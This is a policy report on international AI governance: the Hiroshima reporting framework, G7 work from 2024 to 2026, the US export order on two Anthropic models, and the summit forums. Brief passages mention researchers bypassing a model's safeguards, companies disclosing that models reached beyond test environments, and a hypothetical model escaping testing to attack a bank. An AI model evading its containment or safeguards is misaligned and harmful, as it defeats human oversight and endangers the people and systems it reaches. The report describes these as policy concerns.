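The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers acknowledged the framework in a declaration. The OECD tested the revision with organisations from seven countries and aimed it especially at small and medium-sized firms. It kept the seven sections but changed some of the questions and how organisations answer them.

In the first version of the framework, organisations wrote nearly all their answers as free text. Version 2.0 combines set options with written answers, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for newcomers with a glossary and examples of common practice from earlier reports. The new version also distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications on them or use finished systems, so that each can concentrate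 on the questions relevant to its role. For example, a small firm that buys a model no longer has to work through questions about training data. Version 2.0 also adds questions about AI agents.

Fifteen organisations reported for the first time in October 2026, and nine of them were French. The French organisations range from the legal technology firm Jus Mundi to RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026) sets out that France, which held the G7 presidency, had made participation a priority. This campaign may have done more than the simpler reporting form to bring in new participants. The OECD's list does not show how large each organisation is. Cohere is the only well-known developer of large language models among the 15.

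The October round included seven Japanese organisations, the same number as the first round, as 春夏冬 points out. Japan started the Hiroshima Process, and its companies were the largest national group under the first version.

### Objections and replies

The framework's most serious weakness is that developers can choose not to take part. Meta and xAI have done so without penalty, and customers cannot tell whether a missing report means poor practices or indifference to the scheme. CAIDP called the first reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability" but still wants enforceable law. Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the OECD, regards voluntary participation as part of the design. A voluntary scheme can attract a school or a small consultancy that no frontier AI law would cover, but their participation does little to make up for the absence of a company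 that trains some of the most capable models.

The OECD acknowledges that it does not verify reports. Checking them properly would require access to companies' systems and staff, which an organisation of governments cannot demand from volunteers. Bogen and colleagues suggest a less demanding improvement, in which organisations would state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, when, and with what result, so that readers could tell which claims had been tested. The OECD did not mention this change when it announced version 2.0, though it said that organisations can refer to tools in its catalogue of ways to assess AI.

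Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued the day before the first deadline, argued that a common format would make it easier to compare how companies reduce risks. The reports turned out to be hard to compare. Set options and separate roles should help, but the OECD has not yet published its analysis of the new reports.

Participants strongly oppose any ranking and told the OECD that it could punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their objection is a good argument against scoring organisations on what they disclose, because a company that admitted a failure might rank below one that hid a worse one. But it is a weak reason not to ask every developer the same precise question, such as how many serious incidents it recorded in a year.

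The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants also valued the process as a way to build their own skills and coordination. According to the OECD, several found that it clarified who was responsible for what among their technical, legal and executive staff. These benefits are plausible, particularly for organisations that had never written down their policies, but the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part. A company that mostly pastes links to its website probably learns little from the process.

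Few outsiders seem to use the reports yet. Bogen and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI, and about half of the 110 respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. They recruited respondents through their own networks and specialist mailing lists, so awareness elsewhere is probably lower. They suggest that governments and large customers should take good reports into account when awarding contracts or funding, which would give companies a reason to write them carefully.

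### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 members to build support beyond the G7 for the Hiroshima Process. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as voluntary. Joining does not oblige a government to pass a law or make its companies report. In February 2025, Japan added the Partners' Community for companies, international bodies and others that want to help.

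| Date | Friends Group members | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | None yet |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| February 2026 | 62 | 36 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (members), October 2026 (partners) | 70 | 52 |

The European Union counts as one member. By October 2025 the group included the whole G7, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam. The Philippines, Senegal and Peru joined that winter, according to *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

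The partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and civil society groups such as SaferAI and CAIDP. Partners do not have to report under the framework. IBM and Adobe, for example, are partners but have not published reports.

Attendance suggests that many members are only loosely involved. Representatives of 34 of the 66 members attended the group's second in-person meeting, held in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine countries sent ministers or people of similar rank, and Japan was the only G7 country among them.

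### The Action Plan 2026

At the end of the Tokyo meeting, Japan announced an Action Plan of voluntary work for the next twelve months. A one-page summary from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, names who has taken on each task.

| Task | Who has taken it on |
|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Reporting Framework | OECD, Japan, Thailand |
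| Seminars and online material on AI governance and transparency | Japan, Egypt, Singapore and 15 partners, including Anthropic, Google and SaferAI |
| Studies of how the framework fits with national rules | Japan, Singapore, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Online examples of AI that helps with social problems | Japan and 11 partners, including Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Courses at a new AI Academy | World Bank, Japan |
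| Training for people in developing countries | Microsoft, Japan's development agency and two international bodies |

Under the plan, Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand are the only governments with their own tasks. Most of the tasks are to share information or teach, which may be what countries with few AI specialists need most. The plan sets no target for the number of reports, and no one has committed to persuading the missing developers to take part.

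Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to run workshops on the Reporting Framework, although Thailand was one of the 13 countries whose organisations could not submit a report in January 2026. Thailand is in the process of joining the OECD, which would make its organisations eligible.

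## What G7 leaders and ministers have done on AI since 2024

The Hiroshima Process is only part of the G7's work on AI, and each presidency since Japan's has added its own subjects. Italy added jobs and development in Africa, Canada the use of AI by small firms, and France security, adoption, energy and children's online safety. In June 2026, three days before the leaders met in France, the American government cut off the rest of the G7's access to two of the most capable AI models. By October, G7 ministers were discussing loss of human control over AI.

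### Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025

Under Italy's presidency, G7 industry and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. According to their declaration (G7, 2024), they discussed how digital innovation affects growth and industrial competitiveness, and how AI could help economies and societies develop inclusively and sustainably. In Trento, they also promised to monitor the Code of Conduct.

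Italy's more distinctive subjects were jobs and Africa. Leaders meeting in Apulia in June called for an action plan on AI at work, which labour ministers adopted in September. Italy also launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which works with African partners on computing infrastructure, start-ups and AI adoption. G7 ministers praised the hub in May 2026 but gave no figures for what it had built or whom it had helped. In March 2024 digital ministers agreed to work on a toolkit for using AI in the public sector, and in October they discussed it at a meeting near Como, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

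Canada narrowed the G7's AI agenda to business. At Kananaskis in June 2025 the leaders issued their statement on AI for Prosperity, and in December industry and digital ministers met in Montréal to act on it. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) sets out steps that companies, business associations and governments can take to help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) obtain and use AI. In the meeting's main declaration, the ministers described their purpose as advancing "economic competitiveness and prosperity" (G7, 2025).

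There is a good economic argument for this focus, since a new technology raises productivity only where people use it, and a firm with ten employees may have nobody who can choose or test a system. But a blueprint for buyers of AI has little bearing on how developers build it. Work on risk continued at a lower level during Canada's presidency. Companies filed the first Hiroshima reports that April. In October the Cyber Expert Group, made up of cybersecurity specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, issued a statement on AI. The statement, published by HM Treasury (2025), encouraged authorities to monitor generative AI and AI agents and to deal with new cybersecurity risks early.

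The G7 has kept most of its recent promises on AI, according to Kirton (2026) in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, published by the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. Members' compliance with the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology averaged 91%, and the United States scored 84%. The scores are probably high partly because of the kind of promise involved, since a government can more easily show that it has encouraged small firms to use AI than that it has reduced a danger.

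### The ministers' four priorities in May 2026

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, hosted her G7 colleagues in Paris on 29 May 2026. The ministers set out four priorities in a declaration issued that day: secure AI, adoption, resource efficiency and the protection of minors online (G7, 2026).

On security, the ministers recognised that AI systems may have design flaws and weak cybersecurity, and that malicious users may exploit them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not mention loss of control. They favoured a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and commended the revised Hiroshima reporting scheme. Their main new step was to start discussions with the network of AI safety institutes and the OECD on how to compare methods of assessing risk. Experts from G7 countries will also exchange techniques for detecting AI-generated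 content. France contributed a "meta-detector", an open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same item and compares the results.

The ministers continued Canada's work on AI adoption. With the OECD, they developed a tool that lets small firms assess their readiness for AI, and they planned to offer it on a G7 training site. They also endorsed a shared vocabulary for "openness". Developers use the word for anything from releasing a model's weights to also publishing its code and training data, and the ministers thought this ambiguity could undermine trust. The United States accepted this text, although "open" was reportedly one of the words it had disliked in the 2025 Paris summit statement.

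The third priority, on energy and resources, was the hardest to agree on. AI's effect on energy was the main point of disagreement with the United States, according to the French news agency AFP's account of the meeting in Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). The ministers acknowledged that wider use of AI would increasingly strain electricity grids, but treated this largely as a question of supply. They supported voluntary sharing of good practice and said they were committed to "powering AI now and in the future". The declaration does not mention the climate. Le Hénanff admitted that expecting strong, precise action from the Americans would have been "very ambitious". She said that at the start of the talks they had not even accepted the need to discuss the subject, so from her position the text was progress.

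### Protecting children online

The ministers' most specific agreement was on seven common principles for protecting minors online. The principles include age verification, safety by design (building protection into a service from the start) and parental controls, as 春夏冬 reports. The British government called the agreement the first common approach of its kind in the G7. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, the participants also wanted online platforms, parents and researchers to share more data on how digital services affect children.

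Among their reasons for acting, the ministers cited harms from generative AI, including sexual images of children, intimate images of people who never consented to them, and chatbots that manipulate young users. They noted that some of these harms may affect girls and young women more.

Three weeks later in Évian, the leaders repeated the message and said more about chatbots. In the *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), they asked providers of conversational AI to switch on safety settings for under-18s by default and to add age checks and parental controls "in a timely manner". Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call.

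Le Hénanff said the principles would allow governments to be much more demanding of online platforms. But the principles create no penalties, and the leaders let age checks vary with each country's circumstances and laws. The leaders also wanted these checks to protect privacy, which is difficult because a service usually has to learn something about users to estimate their age. The principles will matter most where national law gives a regulator the power to apply them. In October France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that minors face online, and G7 members have yet to discuss how to launch it.

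### The American order and the Évian summit

On 12 June Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

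The directive came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos has fewer protections, and Anthropic had released it only to selected partners for defensive work. The company replied that most of its other models could have found the same flaw.

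The order showed the other G7 countries in practice that they were dependent. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it highlighted a need to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said that a country cut off from advanced models could be extremely vulnerable, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

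The leaders had already planned a working lunch on AI for 17 June, the last day of the summit. The guest list included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and of six smaller companies: Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. An Indian company also took part. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) points out that every G7 member had a company of its own there, and he sees the guest list as a sign that none of the other members wanted to rely on the United States. Kirton counts only one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and company representatives, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

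Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" and said that democratic governments should decide how to govern AI. The events of the previous week had also raised the question of whether one government should decide for the others.

A proposed "trusted partners" scheme would exempt a limited number of countries or companies from the ban, letting them use American models to strengthen their cyber defences. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites diplomats who said that several delegates had discussed the scheme with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that could be switched off at any moment. He expected progress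 within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

Such a scheme could reconcile the two sides' interests, because defenders abroad would get the model while the United States kept it from most potential attackers. It would not end the dependence that worried Carney, since the United States would presumably choose the partners and could remove them. The G7 does not appear to have set up the scheme. Lutnick lifted most of the restrictions after about three weeks, following direct talks with Anthropic. The company added safeguards against the Amazon researchers' method and offered the government more early access to new models. It still hoped to open Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad.

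The summit's written result on frontier AI was a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, which is mostly about trade and global economic imbalances. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to continue discussing the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, covering the financial sector, productivity and labour markets. They also asked the Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate".

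Finance officials were a sensible choice because cybersecurity experts feared that a tool like Mythos could make attacks on banks much more powerful, and no European bank had been able to use it to check its own systems for weaknesses. But the leaders set no deadline and asked for no report, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether the officials did anything.

### The October statement on frontier models

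On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with his G7 counterparts an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but does not inspect banks itself. Solomon's board would evaluate models, so the Canadian plan was more ambitious than the comparison suggests.

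The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. A chair's statement is the host's account of a discussion, and the other members do not have to agree on its wording. 春夏冬 gives a detailed account based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The statement divides the risks into two kinds. The first comes from the models themselves, namely cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people, in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The May declaration had covered misuse but not loss of control.

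The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce these risks throughout a model's life, including before they deploy it or put it on the market. They did not decide which measures developers should take. As 春夏冬 notes, they also did not discuss halting development, though some Japanese opposition politicians were asking for that.

They also wanted to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about incidents. The subject was urgent for Japan, where the misuse of AI had been cited as one factor in a sharp rise in break-ins to company computer systems, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The ministers discussed how to ensure that cyberattacks involving advanced AI are reported quickly. A shared system would need a definition of an incident and a time limit for reporting one, but the meeting seems to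 have produced neither. Jiji Press reports that the ministers also agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk. The work announced in May had got no further than that.

The ministers planned to use existing bodies for most of this, including the network of AI safety institutes, the international and European standards organisations, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting scheme. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. 春夏冬 sees the use of existing bodies as an advantage for Japan, because it already runs much of the Hiroshima Process and a new institution would have led to competition over its design and leadership.

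The one possible addition is a dedicated high-level group. Its purpose would be to coordinate the parts of the G7 that deal with frontier AI, especially if something serious happened quickly and affected several fields at once. The statement lists four existing channels:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group, which prepares the digital ministers' work;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies, which studied AI in 2026;
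- the Cyber Expert Group, which reports to finance ministers under the French presidency;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7.

This list shows why a high-level group would be useful. If a model escaped its developer's test environment and broke into a bank, all four could have a claim to handle the matter, and none could direct the others. However, the ministers mentioned the group only as an option, and it would coordinate officials without testing any models, so it would fall well short of what Canada had proposed.

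Canada and France went further outside the G7. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, their Paris call of 9 November includes a common framework for evaluating models and commits its supporters to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, which independent outsiders would check. Of the nine companies named on the Évian guest list, all except Google DeepMind were among the first signatories, but no other G7 government was. The commitment's practical effect depends on the standards, which most countries have yet to write for frontier models.

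### Did the G7 move from safety to growth and back?

In their most prominent texts on AI, G7 leaders set out the Code of Conduct in 2023, focused on prosperity in 2025, and asked officials in 2026 to look into the risks of frontier models.

The ministers' work fits the pattern less well. In March 2024 they were already combining growth with monitoring of the Code. Under Canada's presidency, the reporting scheme began operating and the Cyber Expert Group turned to AI, even though the official theme was adoption. Small firms remained a priority in May 2026, and the October statement on frontier risk begins with the gains AI could bring in productivity, public services and science. The G7 therefore kept working on both growth and risk, though the balance between them shifted in the texts that attracted most attention.

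The agenda of 2026 also differs from that of 2023. The Code's seven risks include discrimination and threats to democracy, but neither appears in the two families of risks discussed in October 2026. Loss of control is more explicit than it was in the Code. The G7 told developers in 2023 what they should do, whereas its ministers discussed in October 2026 what developers might do. "Back to safety" therefore overstates the continuity. The main concerns in 2026 were national security and, for countries other than the United States, losing access to American models.

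Bitter finds, however, that digital commitments made up 47% of all the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis, after a rise that began in 2009, and that the share fell at Évian. This measure is of limited use here because it does not separate safety from growth, and Bitter attributes much of the fall to the large number of other commitments that year. He considers the Évian commitments weightier.

Events seem to explain the shift better than the choice of president, since a different host would have faced the same ones. France had made economic imbalances its main theme for 2026, and its ministers' declaration in May was cautious about AI risk. In the following months, the United States issued its order, several companies disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and heads of government issued public warnings.

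### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and appears to have published no plans for AI. Its conduct as host of the G20, the larger group that includes China and India, gives some indication of its likely priorities. On 2 September 2026, G20 innovation ministers meeting in North Carolina called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation, but added that technology should be deployed securely and reliably, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026).

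In 2026 the American government held back two companies' models on security grounds, so it does not oppose every kind of control. It may well keep frontier security on the G7's agenda, particularly cyber defence and competition with China, which Kirton thinks unites all the members. Energy and resources look less likely to stay on the agenda, because the Americans discussed them reluctantly in Paris. An international board with the power to examine American models would be even harder for the government to accept, because it rejects global governance of AI.

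France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026. If the members have not created the high-level group by then, the United States will hold the presidency when they next discuss it.

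## Who takes part in each forum and who does not

The G7 has had the same members throughout the Hiroshima Process, while the signatories have changed at every AI summit. The table counts only countries, because the European Union has joined every text and group in it. The UK government publishes the Bletchley Park list, which now includes New Zealand, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes the Friends Group list. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the ministers' countries, and the Paris and New Delhi rows use the French and Indian governments' lists.

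| Text or group | Countries | United States | China | India | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not counted |
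| G7 | 7 | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Friends Group, October 2025 | 57 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the three African countries at both Bletchley Park and Seoul. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa joined them in Paris.

The Friends Group had grown to 69 countries by August 2026, but its reach is narrow for a group of that size. In October 2025, all 27 EU member states belonged and made up almost half of the group. Seven of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not belong then: Brazil, China, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Philippines and Switzerland have since joined, and Brazil sent an observer to the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo.

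### China's record

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but was not part of the next day's agreement on safety testing. In Seoul it attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreements, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China signed the Paris text, which the United States refused to sign, and both countries endorsed the New Delhi text. One participant in New Delhi, quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, called Chinese participation there "almost nonexistent".

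China has joined the broad declarations but not the agreements in which governments planned to test models together or define dangerous capabilities. It is hard to tell how much of this was China's choice. Hosts decide whom to invite, the G7 has never included China, and the leaders in Seoul endorsed a G7 code that China had no part in writing.

Only three Chinese companies, Z.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments. None of them had published a safety framework by December 2025, whereas twelve of the other seventeen signatories had. Three companies are a small sample, but they were the only signatories whose home government had not endorsed any of the Seoul texts, so they may have felt less pressure to follow through. No Chinese company has reported under the Hiroshima framework.

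The Chinese government has put more effort into the United Nations, where it promotes a "Friends of AI" group for sharing skills and technology. The China Association for Science and Technology describes a session with more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations, including Zambia's ambassador to the UN. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Some countries could easily belong to both the Chinese and Japanese groups of friends, since both mainly offer training and neither requires governments to regulate anything.

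### Companies, scientists and civil society

Governments sign the declarations, and the host has the most control over what outsiders learn about a summit. As chair, the UK government issued the summary of the Bletchley summit in its own name, so the only official account of what participants said about present harms came from the government they were criticising.

Companies take part more directly than any other group outside government. According to the UK Parliament, British officials worked with leading developers before Bletchley Park and encouraged them to publish their safety policies. Companies then signed their own commitments in Seoul and New Delhi, and their chief executives joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian.

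AI developers signed the same text as governments in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could keep this promise without changing anything.

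Companies are also the most active participants in the Friends Group's work. At the Tokyo meeting, 32 of the 38 partner organisations attended, compared with about half of the members, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Action Plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) published after the meeting describes contributions from 20 organisations, nine of them companies. Several contributions are work the companies were already doing. Autodesk, which makes design software, counts the 40 or so "transparency cards" it has published about its products. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, offers its policy recommendations on AI adoption, which it has already promoted to governments in America, Europe and Asia. Sharing existing material is useful to a ministry with no AI staff, but it also puts an industry's advice on its own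 regulation into a plan for governments.

Scientists decide the final content of the International AI Safety Report, and governments only comment on it. Researchers have less control elsewhere. The Paris Call commits researchers, governments and developers to building a common framework for evaluating models. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, was among the research groups that backed it.

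Civil society groups mostly comment from outside, or on texts that others have already drafted. The clearest exception was the governance working group before the Paris summit, whose members included ten civil society organisations. CAIDP was one of the first such groups to join the Hiroshima Process as a partner. In separate statements in June 2025, it asked the G7 leaders to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and asked the G7 data protection authorities for red lines against AI that breaches data protection law. Two weeks later, the leaders' statement on AI was about helping businesses adopt it. CAIDP's partnership with Japan's group evidently gave it little influence over what the G7 leaders wrote.

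Amnesty International, which had signed the protest letter before the Bletchley Park summit, called the New Delhi summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" and said that AI in India was contributing to mass surveillance. It criticized both summits even though their agendas and guest lists were very different, so inviting more governments has not by itself answered the critics of 2023.

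### The part played by poorer countries

India has had the most influence of any developing country, because it co-chaired one summit and hosted the next. Most others have had to work with agendas that richer countries set. Kenya has participated the most of any African state. It signed the texts from Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, belongs to the Friends Group and is the only African member of the network of AI safety institutes.

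A Japanese government document on the first meeting of the Friends Group, in 2025, describes the group as a way to cooperate with countries beyond the G7 and, for developing countries, a chance to train people in AI policy and the Hiroshima Process. By then the G7 had finished both the Code of Conduct and the questionnaire, and countries that joined could learn to apply these texts but had not helped to write them.

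Two items in the Action Plan go a little further, because they give the people who will use a document a chance to influence it. Singapore's media regulator planned to compare the Code, which is no longer a draft, with the guidelines of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Thailand's foreign ministry planned a workshop with the OECD and the British and Japanese foreign ministries to test a draft policy toolkit and collect comments from the region.

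Wider participation has sometimes changed what a text covers. Ministers from countries including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda wrote in Seoul that safety tests must consider "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". Twenty-one months later, in New Delhi, thirteen developers promised to improve their testing across languages. The ministers' statement may not have led to this promise, and India had its own reasons for wanting it. But the G7's Code, which no developing country helped write, has no provision for developers to test in more than one language.

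### The case for small groups

Supporters of small groups argue that a few like-minded governments can act faster, trust one another with sensitive information and regulate most of the companies that matter. On the last point, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects training a frontier model to become so expensive that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. The supply chain for advanced chips is even narrower, with many steps depending on one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

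Belfield proposes starting with allies, who would harmonise their national rules through an international agency. The agency could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the summits. Only countries that met its standards could import the best chips, which would give others a reason to join. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan for a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to build frontier models with less computing power or with chips spread over many sites.

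The record gives only limited support to the argument that smaller groups move faster. The G7 took just over five months to go from its leaders' lunch to a finished Code, and Britain took about as long to get 28 countries, including China, to endorse a declaration. A wide group can also move quickly if the text commits its members to little.

Trust has been harder to maintain. The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models made no exception for the other G7 countries. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the meeting on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither did Google or Meta.

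Stanciuc names six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but it seems to include everyone who attended, because apart from France, the host, it matches the list of visiting heads of state and government in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, also said Japan had decided not to sign because it was too early to commit to one approach.

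OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, but none of the six governments is their own. France, Finland and the Netherlands have some power over them through the EU's AI Act, which applies to models sold in Europe. Most leading developers are subject to the laws of a G7 member, but the United States, which has jurisdiction over most of them, has been the least willing member to accept international rules.

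### The case for wide groups

A wide forum can claim more legitimacy because AI will affect countries that have no say over how companies build it. It can also include China, where no group of Western allies can regulate developers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system centred on the UN. It was written for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, and its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. It argues that no country or region can contain AI's risks alone or avoid the effects. Differences in development and priorities make cooperation difficult, so it calls for poorer countries to be represented from the start.

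China stands to gain from this argument because it has a strong position at the UN and is not a member of the G7. The argument still has merit, because the G7 could do little about a Chinese developer if criminals used the developer's model against a G7 member.

Zeng and colleagues also disagree with Belfield about chips. Belfield sees access to chips as the incentive for other countries to join a common system. Zeng and colleagues write that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and are reducing the room for cooperation. If they are right, allies who start alone may have nothing left to offer when they want others to join. On Belfield's view, though, a wide forum without such an incentive can produce only texts that require nothing of their signatories.

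So far, the texts with the most signatories have committed them to very little, including China and the United States. Both countries have signed some of the same texts, but this has not led to any common limit on frontier models. The UN has the widest membership, but the rules of its new Dialogue on AI exclude negotiation.

### Did smaller groups agree on more specific duties?

The next table sets the number of countries behind a text beside the most specific duty in it.

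| Text | Countries | Most specific duty |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 | Developers install ways to shut down their models |
| G7 Code of Conduct, 2023 | 7 | Developers test for seven named risks and report on each significant release |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | 10 | Governments ensure outside tests of models developed at home |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Ministers aim to propose thresholds for severe risk by the next summit |
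| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | None |

Smaller groups agreed on more specific duties, but size may not be the main reason. The hosts chose small groups when they already wanted duties for developers, and large ones when they wanted to discuss access. Most countries also have no frontier developer, so a duty to test models "developed in our jurisdictions", as ministers in Seoul put it, would require nothing of them.

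Some cases don't fit the pattern. In Seoul, the 27 ministers described dangerous capabilities in more detail than the ten leaders had the day before. The G7 leaders at Évian, one of the smallest groups, wrote a single paragraph on frontier AI, which set no deadline.

The clearest exception is Pax Silica, the American-led AI supply chain alliance. In June 2026, 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The alliance's members include Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which signed the Paris Call less than five months later. The same governments can support quite different texts depending on who convenes them, so shared views on trade or security are a poor guide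 to whether a group will agree on safety.

The strictest promise in either forum is the one companies made at Seoul to halt models that they cannot make safe enough. The signatories came from North America, Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The other companies accepted this wording even though a Chinese company took part, but the Chinese signatories have done the least to put it into practice.

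## How much attention each forum gives to frontier risk and to social wellbeing

Governments wrote more paragraphs about frontier risk than about any other subject at the first two AI summits, but none about it in Paris and New Delhi. The change brought little more attention to people whom AI already harms, because most of the space went to access and development. In 2023 the G7 put frontier risk and existing harms in one list and left developers to decide how much weight to give each. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers wrote more paragraphs about children's online safety than about severe risk.

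### Six texts sorted by subject

The comparison covers the Code of Conduct, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration and the G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026. Each paragraph goes under the subject that takes up more than half of its words, and a paragraph without such a subject counts as general. In the Code the unit is the action, and the introduction does not count. A bullet point counts separately only if it is a complete sentence. The subjects are:

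- **Frontier risk:** weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control through the most capable models, and the testing of such models.
- **Present harms and rights:** bias, privacy, deception, copyright, jobs and the protection of children.
- **Access and development:** sharing AI's benefits, resources and skills more widely, including for health and education.
- **Growth and adoption:** innovation, productivity, and the use of AI by businesses and public services.
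- **Environment:** energy, natural resources and climate.

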